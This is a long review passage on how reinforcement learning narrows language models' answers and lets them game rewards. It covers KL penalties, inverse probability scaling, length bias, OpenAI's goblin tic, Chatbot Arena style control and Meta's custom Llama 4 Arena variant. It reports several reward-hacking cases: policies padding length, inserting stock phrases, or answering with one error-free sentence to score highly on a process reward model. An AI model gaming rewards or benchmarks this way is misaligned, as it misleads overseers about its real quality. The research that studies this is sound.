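MARA gave good responses a larger bonus the rarer they were under π_ref. Putting this reward into the exponential formula cancels π_ref(y), so all good responses end up equally likely. In the experiment with the answers 1 and 2, many runs produced both about equally often and still earned nearly full reward. However, MARA equalises the probabilities of individual responses, so a strategy with a thousand possible wordings would still get far more probability than one with ten.

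The gains were less clear in open-ended chat. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against one reward model and scored its answers with another. The better version of MARA scored 1.60 on the second model, compared with 1.32 for GRPO, and gave an average of 4.62 functionally distinct answers per prompt, compared with 3.96. But a measure of variety in meaning was 0.193 for both, down from 0.220 before training. GRPO had barely changed the number of distinct answers, which was 4.01 before training, and had increased variety in wording. A reward model's scores differ from one answer to the next, so this setting also doesn't isolate the equal-reward case.

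### Does the type of penalty matter?

Some researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL, which many textbooks describe as "mode-seeking". The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is reputed to cover every mode. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point to the field's reliance on the reverse KL when discussing why training with verifiable rewards often lowers pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. They propose other divergences as a remedy.

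GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook description applies when the model is too simple to match its target, which isn't true of a large language model. They derive the optimum under a forward penalty as

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two responses with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio, so switching to the forward KL wouldn't help the rare strategy in the algebra example. It does help when rewards differ. In the example with lists and β = 0.1, the forward penalty leaves about 15% of responses as prose, compared with under 3% for the reverse penalty. As β falls further, the share of prose shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. The choice of divergence can therefore limit how far a flawed bonus spreads, though a weak enough penalty of either kind still lets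 it dominate.

Another approach keeps the reverse KL and changes the reference distribution. *SAGE* (2026) reshapes it with a guide function and reports gains in both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k on difficult mathematics. This fits the exponential formula, in which the optimum is always a reweighted version of the reference distribution.

### Why full support doesn't prevent collapse

With a KL penalty, every response the reference policy could give keeps a probability above zero at the optimum, which seems to contradict this concentration. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) show this property, called full support, in a lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train one model to insert errors into reasoning steps and another to detect them. Partly to avoid mode collapse, they add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability more evenly.

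The lemma follows from the exponential formula, since exp(r/β) is never zero. But a probability can be positive and still too small to matter. In the example with lists, prose keeps about 3% of the probability at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, it keeps less than one part in 10²¹⁶, so nobody would ever see it in a sample. Full support would also hold without any penalty, because language models turn their internal scores into probabilities with softmax, which gives every token a positive probability as long as the scores are finite.

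The KL penalty puts a lower bound on each response's probability. If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by D and the penalty's coefficient is β, the optimum cannot reduce any response's probability by more than a factor of exp(D/β) relative to the reference model. With D = 1 and β = 1, that factor is about 2.7, so the penalty protects variety. With D = 1 and β = 0.01, it is exp(100), so the bound gives practically no protection.

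The entropy bonus does something that the KL penalty cannot. GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding one with weight η changes the optimum to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β + η)).

The power on the reference probability is less than 1, which makes the starting preferences more even. If η equals β, a 90/10 split between two individual answers with equal rewards becomes 75/25. Differences in reward still have an exponential effect, so a flawed bonus can dominate here too if both weights are small.

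### How learning can widen the gap

An optimum is where training would end under ideal conditions. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) study how training gets there when it maximises average reward alone. They argue that this objective causes collapse even when outcomes are equally good.

Their model of training has a fixed set of outcomes, each with its own adjustable score, and a softmax that turns the scores into probabilities. Training moves the scores continuously in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i, and let its advantage a_i be its reward minus the current average. The score of outcome i then rises at the rate p_i · a_i, because the policy samples common outcomes more often and so reinforces them more often. The ratio between two outcomes changes according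 to

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

In the earlier example, algebra and code both start with an advantage of 0.5, because a correct answer earns 1 and the average reward is 0.5. The score for algebra initially rises at a rate of 0.45 × 0.5, or 0.225, and the score for code at only 0.025. As algebra becomes more common, its lead grows. Solving the equations for this example shows that the ratio of algebra to code grows from 9 to 1 to about 80 to 1 by the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, even though both strategies earn the same reward for a correct answer.

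Sinha and colleagues' theorem is narrower than their claim that this collapse is inevitable whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or algorithm. The drift stops when every outcome in use earns the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. A KL penalty changes the objective, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that the exact gradient then leads towards the exponential optimum, where the 90/10 split survives. A small β weakens that pull, so a run of ordinary length may not recover the split. The drift also depends on the update rule. The natural gradient, which measures each step by how much it changes the distribution, changes each score by a_i alone and leaves equally rewarded outcomes in their original ratio. Language models also have no separate score for each answer, since all their answers share the same weights.

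The proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. This cancels the extra reinforcement that common outcomes receive. The score of outcome i now changes at the rate

r_i − p_i · (sum of all rewards),

which is zero when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Algebra and code would end at 50% each, and wrong answers at zero. With graded rewards, the method makes a larger sacrifice, because an answer worth half as much as the best one would still appear half as often.

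Sinha and colleagues combine the method with GRPO. They estimate an outcome's probability from its frequency in each sampled group, and they set a minimum for the estimate so that rare outcomes don't produce huge rewards. They tested this with Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid answers. Its three tasks are to find causal graphs that fit the results of interventions, block structures that match a view from above, and logical expressions that fit given inputs and outputs. Every valid answer earned a reward of 1. The table gives the percentage of all valid answers that each trained model found, including a model trained with FlowRL, a method designed to match the distribution of rewards.

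| Training method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

These are large gains on tasks where the reward was correct, which supports the view that concentration doesn't require a flawed reward. The comparison is between trained models, though, so it doesn't show how many of the original model's answers GRPO lost. The method is also sensitive to its settings. On causal graphs, the recovery rate was only 17.6% with groups of four responses, barely above ordinary GRPO, and the 43.9% in the table is the best result from the 15 combinations of settings tested.

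Results on designing drug molecules are harder to interpret. On the ALL-AMIDE task, Sinha and colleagues report that REINVENT, an established method, found an average of one molecule above the lower quality threshold, while their own method found 1,478. GX-Chen and colleagues report 5,433 for REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold. Sinha and colleagues allowed only 5,000 evaluations, but that alone doesn't explain the gap, because REINVENT found its first 100 such molecules after about 1,400 evaluations in the other study. Some other difference in set-up must have weakened REINVENT in Sinha and colleagues' test, so the HypoSpace results are better evidence for their method.

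Inverse probability scaling also requires a way to tell whether two responses count as the same outcome. A program can check this for causal graphs, but for essays or proofs, a developer would first have to define the strategies and build a classifier for them.

### Correct answers that sampling misses

In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trace the loss of diversity to two biases. To study these biases, they assume that training samples a finite set of responses from the starting model and gives the correct ones a reward of 1. All other responses receive 0, including correct ones that were never sampled.

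Selection bias arises because common correct responses are more likely to appear in the sample than rare ones. In 100 draws, a response with a 5% probability appears at least once 99% of the time, while one with a 0.1% probability appears less than 10% of the time. A correct response that isn't sampled loses probability, just as an incorrect one would. This changes the relative probabilities of correct responses, which the exact optimum with full information would preserve.

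Reinforcement bias is the tendency of common correct responses to gain more probability. Gai and colleagues prove that once training has found every correct response, each one's gain is proportional to its starting probability. Proportional gains leave the ratios between responses unchanged, although the paper describes the larger gains as disproportionate. In the earlier example, algebra gains 45 percentage points and code gains 5, so the split is still 90/10. In their model, therefore, only selection bias narrows the range of correct answers. Sinha and colleagues' feedback loop is a separate effect, since it occurs even when the reward of every outcome is known.

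Differential smoothing changes the reward in opposite ways for correct and incorrect responses:

correct: r(y) − γ_p · log π_ref(y)

incorrect: r(y) + γ_n · log π_ref(y).

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so correct responses receive a bonus, with a larger one for less likely responses. Incorrect responses receive a penalty, which lowers their total share. According to the exponential formula, the optimum raises each correct response's reference probability to the power 1 − γ_p/β. If γ_p is half of β, a 90/10 split between two individual correct responses becomes 75/25. If γ_p equals β, it becomes 50/50, the same result as MARA. The practical version, DS-GRPO, adds these terms to GRPO's advantages and uses the probabilities of the policy that generated the samples.

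This bonus could encourage format gaming because, as written, it depends on the probability of the whole response. That probability usually falls with every added token, so a long correct answer tends to receive a larger bonus than a short one. Developers using the method should therefore monitor response length.

Gai and colleagues report that, on five mathematics benchmarks, DS-GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy by 0.2 to 2.9 points over GRPO and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. They also compared both methods with the starting model using many more attempts. The table shows the change in pass@k, in percentage points, relative to that model.

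| Attempts (k) | 1 | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +9.49 | +7.45 | +10.25 | +5.14 | −1.44 | −3.80 |
| DS-GRPO | +12.73 | +7.41 | +9.81 | +6.81 | +2.67 | +1.60 |

GRPO did worse than the starting model only when both were allowed thousands of attempts, which suggests that the solutions it had lost were mostly very rare ones. DS-GRPO stayed above the starting model throughout, although it was slightly worse than GRPO at 16 and 128 attempts. The gain from smoothing is therefore less uniform than Gai and colleagues claim, since they report improvement at every number of attempts (k).

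More variety isn't always useful, either. Gai and colleagues added an ordinary entropy bonus, which spreads probability over correct and incorrect responses alike. It lowered pass@8 by 9% on logic puzzles with an average of 1.5 distinct correct solutions, and by 6% on mathematics problems with 3.7. It raised pass@8 by 1% on an arithmetic game with 6.5 solutions, and by 3.4% on a harder version with 15.7. Four tasks are too few to establish that the bonus helps more when there are more correct solutions, but the pattern is plausible, because spreading probability more widely mostly produces mistakes when only one or two approaches work.

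### A preference for familiar text

These explanations apply even when the reward is correct. When the reward comes from human preferences, the labels can also narrow the model's answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) cites a 2025 paper, *Verbalized Sampling*, for the finding that biases in preference data reduce diversity. The relevant bias is typicality bias, annotators' tendency to prefer text that feels familiar.

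The exponential formula shows why this could matter. A pretrained model gives high probability to text that resembles its training data, so log π_ref(y) is a rough measure of familiarity. Suppose that annotators' preference for the familiar adds α · log π_ref(y) to the learned reward. Between two answers of equal true quality, the optimum then has the ratio

[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)]^(1 + α/β).

This bias sharpens the model's distribution, the reverse of differential smoothing. If α, the strength of annotators' bias towards familiar text, equals β, the weight of the KL penalty, optimisation squares the ratio between two answers' original probabilities. A 90/10 split then becomes 81 to 1, or about 99/1, even though no annotator thought the common answer was better in substance. A smaller β makes the effect stronger. The bias could favour a familiar layout in the same way as a familiar opinion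 or plot.

The effect of typicality bias should be strongest on open-ended prompts, where many answers are equally good and differ mainly in familiarity. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, the post-trained model Qwen3-8B named only 18 different shades in 100 responses to a request to name a shade of blue. The paper's method, which rewards a response for differing from others once it passes a quality threshold, raised the number to 40. The initial result doesn't show that typicality bias was the cause, since a pretrained model may also name some shades much more often than others. A checker that scores only final answers doesn't reward familiar wording, so if a model's answers narrow while it trains on such a reward, typicality bias in that reward can't be the reason. The starting model may still have learned to favour familiar answers from earlier training on human preferences.

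## Length, markup and verbal tics in trained models

Early users of RLHF noticed that it made answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a policy's gain in reward came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO in three settings. WebGPT has long answers to general questions, which people compared in pairs. Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one. RLCD has assistant conversations in which a language model wrote both replies, one of them after a prompt such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

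### Gains within length bands

Singhal and colleagues grouped responses by length into 20-token bands and compared the average reward in each band before and after PPO. If training had only lengthened the answers, the average within each band would have stayed the same. They then averaged the changes across bands, weighted by the number of responses in each, to estimate how much of the reward gain came from something other than length.

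| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bands | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain within bands | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain, because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few bands held many responses from both models. In another run with triple the KL penalty weight, WebGPT answers averaged 120 tokens and 15% of the gain was within bands, compared with 19% for RLCD. Length therefore accounted for most of the gain in these two settings under either penalty. In Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had less to gain by writing more.

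### Rewarding length and nothing else

A longer answer may also be more informative, so these shares don't reveal how much of the gain was format gaming. For a further test, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|.

The reward is highest when a response has exactly L tokens, where L is 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table shows how often AlpacaFarm preferred each method's answers to the starting model's, with the average length in tokens in brackets. AlpacaFarm is a set of 12 automated judges that run on OpenAI's models and imitate human preferences.

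| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The learned reward and the length reward, which only counts tokens, produced win rates within two percentage points of each other in every setting. The improvement in win rates alone therefore doesn't show that the reward model captured what people value.

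The judges' preference for long answers can't fully explain this. In WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than the length reward did but won less often. Removing the KL penalty also made answers longer and less successful in those settings. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy reaches the target length by adding description. A reward for length alone may therefore have improved the answers somewhat.

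### Attempts to limit length

The clearest sign of wasted length comes from a countermeasure in which Singhal and colleagues rescaled the rewards during PPO using a running mean and standard deviation. On WebGPT, this cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges still preferred the shorter answers in 49% of comparisons with those from standard PPO. The roughly 100 extra tokens had raised the average reward from −0.05 to 0.25 but added almost nothing that the judges valued. This is close to the definition of format gaming, although automated judges are a weak gold measure. The result didn't hold on RLCD, where rescaling cut the average only from 94 to 82 tokens and the win rate against standard PPO was 41%.

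Other changes to PPO were less useful. With a length penalty, the reward failed to rise in WebGPT and Stack. Excluding responses above a length threshold from the updates caused the same failure in Stack and RLCD. In every run that succeeded, answers were still longer than the starting model's, and the final reward was lower than with standard PPO.

These results prompted the researchers to examine the reward models. A rule that always picked the longer response agreed with the preference labels only 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and learned reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The reward models were therefore much more biased towards length than one would expect from the labels alone, most of all in WebGPT.

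Singhal and colleagues tracked each comparison over several passes of reward-model training to find out why. On most pairs, the model gave the two responses nearly equal scores throughout. Its confident predictions, including most of the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer response. Length was apparently easy to learn, and the model learned little else from the data.

They also balanced the data so that, for each difference in length, the preferred response was shorter as often as it was longer. In WebGPT, this removed the correlation with length but left the reward model only 52.6% accurate, barely better than guessing. In RLCD, the correlation fell only to 0.62. Balancing worked better on Stack, where the resulting policy averaged 148 tokens, well below the starting model's 203, and the judges preferred its answers to standard PPO's in 57% of comparisons. This suggests that PPO doesn't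 inevitably lengthen answers if the data contain other patterns that the reward model can learn. A separate reward model for harmlessness had a correlation with length of about −0.3, perhaps because a short refusal is often harmless.

### What later work has confirmed and changed

Answers also lengthen with newer models and other training methods. Singhal and colleagues found that DPO raised the average length to 164 tokens in WebGPT, 248 in Stack and 68 in RLCD. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard GRPO doubled Qwen3-8B's average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated chat benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The paper's method, which rescales rewards within each sampled group, raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8 while adding only seven tokens to the average length. Much of the extra length under GRPO was therefore unnecessary for a high score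 on this benchmark.

Length bias can also depend on how training uses a reward. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) compared methods using ArmoRM, a reward model whose developers had corrected its scores for length. Methods that trained directly on the scores showed little tendency to lengthen answers. DPO and SimPO, a related method, used the scores only to label responses as preferred or rejected, and they showed more length bias. The researchers suggest that this conversion may have brought the bias back. One possible reason is that a preference label records which response scored higher but not by how much, so a tiny advantage for a longer answer counts as much as a large one.

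The developers of the reasoning model *MiniMax-M1* (2025) encountered length bias while training with a generative reward model, a language model that judges responses. They tried more varied training data, adversarial examples and changes to the reward model's architecture, but testing and correcting the reward model in advance frequently failed to prevent the bias during reinforcement learning. They then monitored length throughout training and recalibrated the reward model whenever answers grew in a way that suggested exploitation. Their experience fits the argument of Lamparth and colleagues that a repair can pass tests on a fixed set of responses and still fail on those the policy later produces. The developers also used a format statistic as an early warning, although they still had to decide which increases in length were harmful.

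### OpenAI's goblins

Some habits involve a few words and barely change the length or layout of an answer. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". A technical term may recur for good reason, so identifying a tic takes repeated observations in comparable contexts. They found few comparable measurements for the newest models, so most evidence on current tics comes from users' reports.

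OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually detailed account of how one tic arose. The company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. OpenAI says that no drop in an evaluation score or spike in a training metric pointed to the cause, as might happen with an ordinary bug. The company began investigating because users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include "goblin" in their check for verbal tics.

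The investigators first counted words and found that ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often after GPT-5.1's release, and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, and the increases did not seem alarming at the time. A few months later, staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, which prompted a second analysis.

This time, the investigators broke down mentions of "goblin" by personality, the conversation style that ChatGPT users could choose. One option, "Nerdy", told the model to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension through language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT. A fashion picked up from the internet would probably have been spread more evenly across personalities.

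The Nerdy instructions alone could have produced playful metaphors, but mentions of goblins and gremlins had grown from one model release to the next, so the investigators suspected the rewards used to train models to follow personality instructions. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

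This comparison identifies a reward that favoured text with creatures in it, but it doesn't show whether the creature words themselves raised the scores. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. A matched test, like the one Zhang and colleagues ran for bold text, would have replaced the creature and left the rest of the output unchanged. OpenAI doesn't report such a test or how much higher the scores were.

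A third of the mentions occurred without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward was used only with it. The investigators therefore tracked the words during training both with and without the prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. In an invented example, the rate might triple from 1% to 3% of responses with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. A model uses the same weights for all its answers, so an update that makes a word more likely in one context can also make it more likely in others. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably spread from the Nerdy training. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would have tested this more directly, but the company describes no such run.

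### The spread through reused outputs

The habit could also spread through reused training data. Developers often use a model's responses from reinforcement learning for supervised fine-tuning. If some highly rewarded responses mention goblins, fine-tuning on them teaches the model to mention goblins more often, and its later responses supply still more examples. Fine-tuning can reinforce the habit without the original reward, even when the examples don't include the Nerdy prompt.

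OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a word count alone can't show whether a word belongs in an answer. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. This is consistent with the habit having entered the general training data, although other differences between the two models may also have affected how often they used the words.

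OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often. For future training, it removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. When employees noticed the habit in Codex, the company added an instruction to the text that Codex gives the model before each task. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reproduces the instruction, which was never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were unambiguously relevant. Wired had reported the instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation. An instruction like this suppresses a habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI gives no results for a model trained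 after the changes to the reward and data.

The account is the company's own, and nobody outside it has the rewards or training data needed to check the cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post, gives some independent evidence that the words became more common. It quotes the operators of Chatbot Arena, who confirmed the rise from GPT models' answers on their site, where no instruction told the models to avoid mentioning creatures. The post's author also asked five GPT models, ten times each, what they would like to discuss in a conversation about fantasy. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the three later models never did. Ten samples per model are far too few to detect a habit of this kind, because a model that mentioned goblins in 1% of its answers would produce none in ten attempts about 90% of the time.

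Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested whether a verbal habit spreads across system prompts in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach each model to say "goblin" under one system prompt, then measured how often it used the word under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama used the word in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and in an average of 50.5% under the others. For Qwen, the figures were 56.0% and 39.4%. A habit learned in one context can evidently spread to others, although the models in these experiments learned the word by imitation, without any reward.

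The same study suggests that a playful personality may not be enough to cause such a spread. Under a prompt called "Playful Mentor", which is closer to Nerdy, the goblin mention rate was 61.9 percentage points higher with the training prompt than with the others. Across four behaviours, including goblin mentions, the behaviour tended to stay more confined to the training prompt when that prompt put the model in an internal state further from its default. Earlier training under the default prompt weakened this confinement. For example, after a model was trained on goblins this way, sycophancy it learned under other prompts spread more widely, and the gap between the training prompt and the rest fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. If OpenAI's larger models behave similarly, the reuse of outputs in general training may have contributed more to the spread than the Nerdy reward did directly.

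Zhao and colleagues also prevented most of the spread by adding a KL penalty that kept the model's answers under the default prompt close to the original model's, while letting its answers under the training prompt change. Llama's average mention rate under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, and its rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 64.0%.

Whether the goblins count as format gaming depends on where they appeared. A creature metaphor might be a reasonable way to sound playful to someone who had chosen the Nerdy personality. It had no such purpose elsewhere, but those answers weren't earning the Nerdy reward. OpenAI gave good evidence of an unintended reward and an unwanted habit, but it published no measurements of how the habit affected quality, so its evidence doesn't show that quality stagnated or fell as reward rose.

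### How Chatbot Arena adjusts for style

A leaderboard can act as a proxy reward even if nobody trains directly on its scores, because developers who choose between versions of a model by rank favour whatever earns votes. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public votes, ran into this problem in 2024, when the small, cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked among far stronger models. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, examined the model's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It noted GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused too many requests, so style was only one possible explanation for the ranking.

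The site's operators responded with style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. The Arena's ordinary scores come from a Bradley–Terry model that gives each language model a single strength, s. Style control adds terms for differences in style:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The four values of z measure how the answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each is based on the difference between the two answers divided by their sum, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates all the strengths and the style coefficients γ together from the votes. A model that wins mainly when its answers are longer gets less credit for those wins, because the length term already accounts for part of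 them.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headers at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in normalised length would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so much of the apparent preference for lists may have been a preference for length. The table shows how the overall ranks of some models changed.

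| Model | No control | Length only | Markup only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

These shifts isolate the effect of style only if nothing else causes both length and quality, which the votes can't verify. LMSYS notes that the analysis is observational and that such a common cause may exist. For instance, working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer longer and more likely to be correct, so controlling for length could underrate the model. The regression also gives each style feature one coefficient for all prompts, although a list is more useful for some prompts than others. The adjusted ranking is a useful supplement to the original, but it isn't a definitive measure of quality.

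### The Llama 4 Maverick variant

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on the Arena, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software developer Willison at first took this to be the released model's rank, but then noticed that Meta's announcement attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version" (*Initial impressions of Llama 4*, 2025). In a statement on 8 April, which Willison reproduces, the Arena's operators, by then called LMArena, said Meta should have made clearer that this was a custom model optimised for human preference. They promised to add the public version to the leaderboard and released more than 2,000 of the variant's contests for inspection. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid custom versions.

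Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the Llama 4 variant on LMArena gave longer answers than the public model and filled them with emojis. With style control switched on, the variant fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The public model, which LMArena rated later, ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

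The variant placed fifth under style control, so length and markup explain only part of its success with voters. Meta said it had optimised the variant for "conversationality" but didn't publish how, so the remaining advantage could have come from better conversation or from features of style that the regression left out. The original version of style control left out emojis, for example. LMArena added them in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, along with a five-step sentiment scale from very negative to very positive, after noticing that newer models on the site were more emotionally expressive.

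## Collapse onto one template under a flawed reward

The Arena variant's emojis and OpenAI's goblins changed the style of answers that were otherwise usable. In other cases, a flawed reward has turned almost the whole answer into a template, and its quality has plainly fallen. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) recorded an early example in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using one reward model and a range of KL penalty weights, and asked people to compare the results with summaries written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, until people preferred them less as the reward rose.

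The paper's appendix contains eight summaries from a policy whose KL divergence from its starting model had reached about 250. All eight include a run of three question marks, the phrase "negatively effecting" and some form of the invented word "thoghtwise", and most end with "pls halp". Each still describes its own post. The summary of a post about a broken fridge, for example, is about a landlord who "stubbornly postponees" the repair. The policy had learned a single complaint template, which it filled with details from each post. Because people judged the summaries, this is clear over-optimisation, although the paper doesn't report how often the stock phrases appeared across the policy's full output.

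### A reward for making no mistakes

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) produced a more extreme collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition. The only reward came from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They ran the training with two such models and tracked how many final answers were correct.

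The two reward models need different formulas to turn step scores r₁, …, r_n into one reward:

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B: R = min(r₁, …, r_n)

Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B: R = r_n.

The Qwen model was trained to find the first error, so its lowest step score indicates whether the solution contains one. The Skywork model estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer from each point, so its last score uses the most information.

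With the Qwen reward, the policy reached the maximum score of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and its accuracy fell to 0%. It answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The minimum makes this a winning answer. Each step's score depends only on the text up to that point, so a later step can't change the earlier scores, and

min(r₁, …, r_n, r_{n+1}) ≤ min(r₁, …, r_n).

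Adding a step can lower the reward or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Suppose that a sound step scores 1, a faulty one scores 0, and each step of a real attempt has a 90% chance of being sound. A ten-step attempt then gets an average reward of about 0.35, while a harmless opening sentence always gets 1. A complete and correct solution would also get 1, but this policy almost never found one.

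The sentence contains no mathematical error, so the reward model's score for it wasn't necessarily wrong. The flaw was in counting the absence of errors as a solution. The model's scores also depended little on the question, falling by only 0.07 on average when Tiwari and colleagues deleted it from ordinary worked solutions.

The minimum doesn't explain why one sentence displaced all other harmless openings, which could presumably have earned the same reward. A possible cause is the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe, in which common outcomes receive more reinforcement. The weight of any KL penalty would matter too, but the paper doesn't report it.

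### The same failure in a stronger model

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, had already seen a similar collapse with a different reward model. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a close approximation to the minimum step score. This worked well at first, and the best checkpoint of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training and 48.3% after training on known answers instead.

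At about training step 270, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The policy had begun to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to give no answer at all. The same problem appeared in every experiment that used this process reward alone. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the design of the reward model, which processes text from left to right and so scores a step without information about whether anything follows it.

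To fix this, they supplied known answers for about 800 of the problems and added a reward for matching them. Training then remained stable, and the best checkpoint averaged 53.3%. An empty reply can't match a known answer, so training on even a small number of these problems favours finished solutions.

The early gains also show that rewarding the minimum doesn't immediately produce empty answers. Cheng and colleagues' starting model could already solve many of its training problems, so real solutions earned high rewards from the beginning. That may be why it took longer to collapse than the smaller model on AIME, though the two studies also used different reward models and training settings.

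### A reward for sounding close to the answer

With the Skywork reward, Tiwari and colleagues' policy kept writing full solutions. Its reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but its accuracy on the training problems never exceeded 4%, equivalent to little more than one problem on a year's 30-problem AIME. The researchers call the output "performative complexity", meaning elaborate but wrong reasoning.

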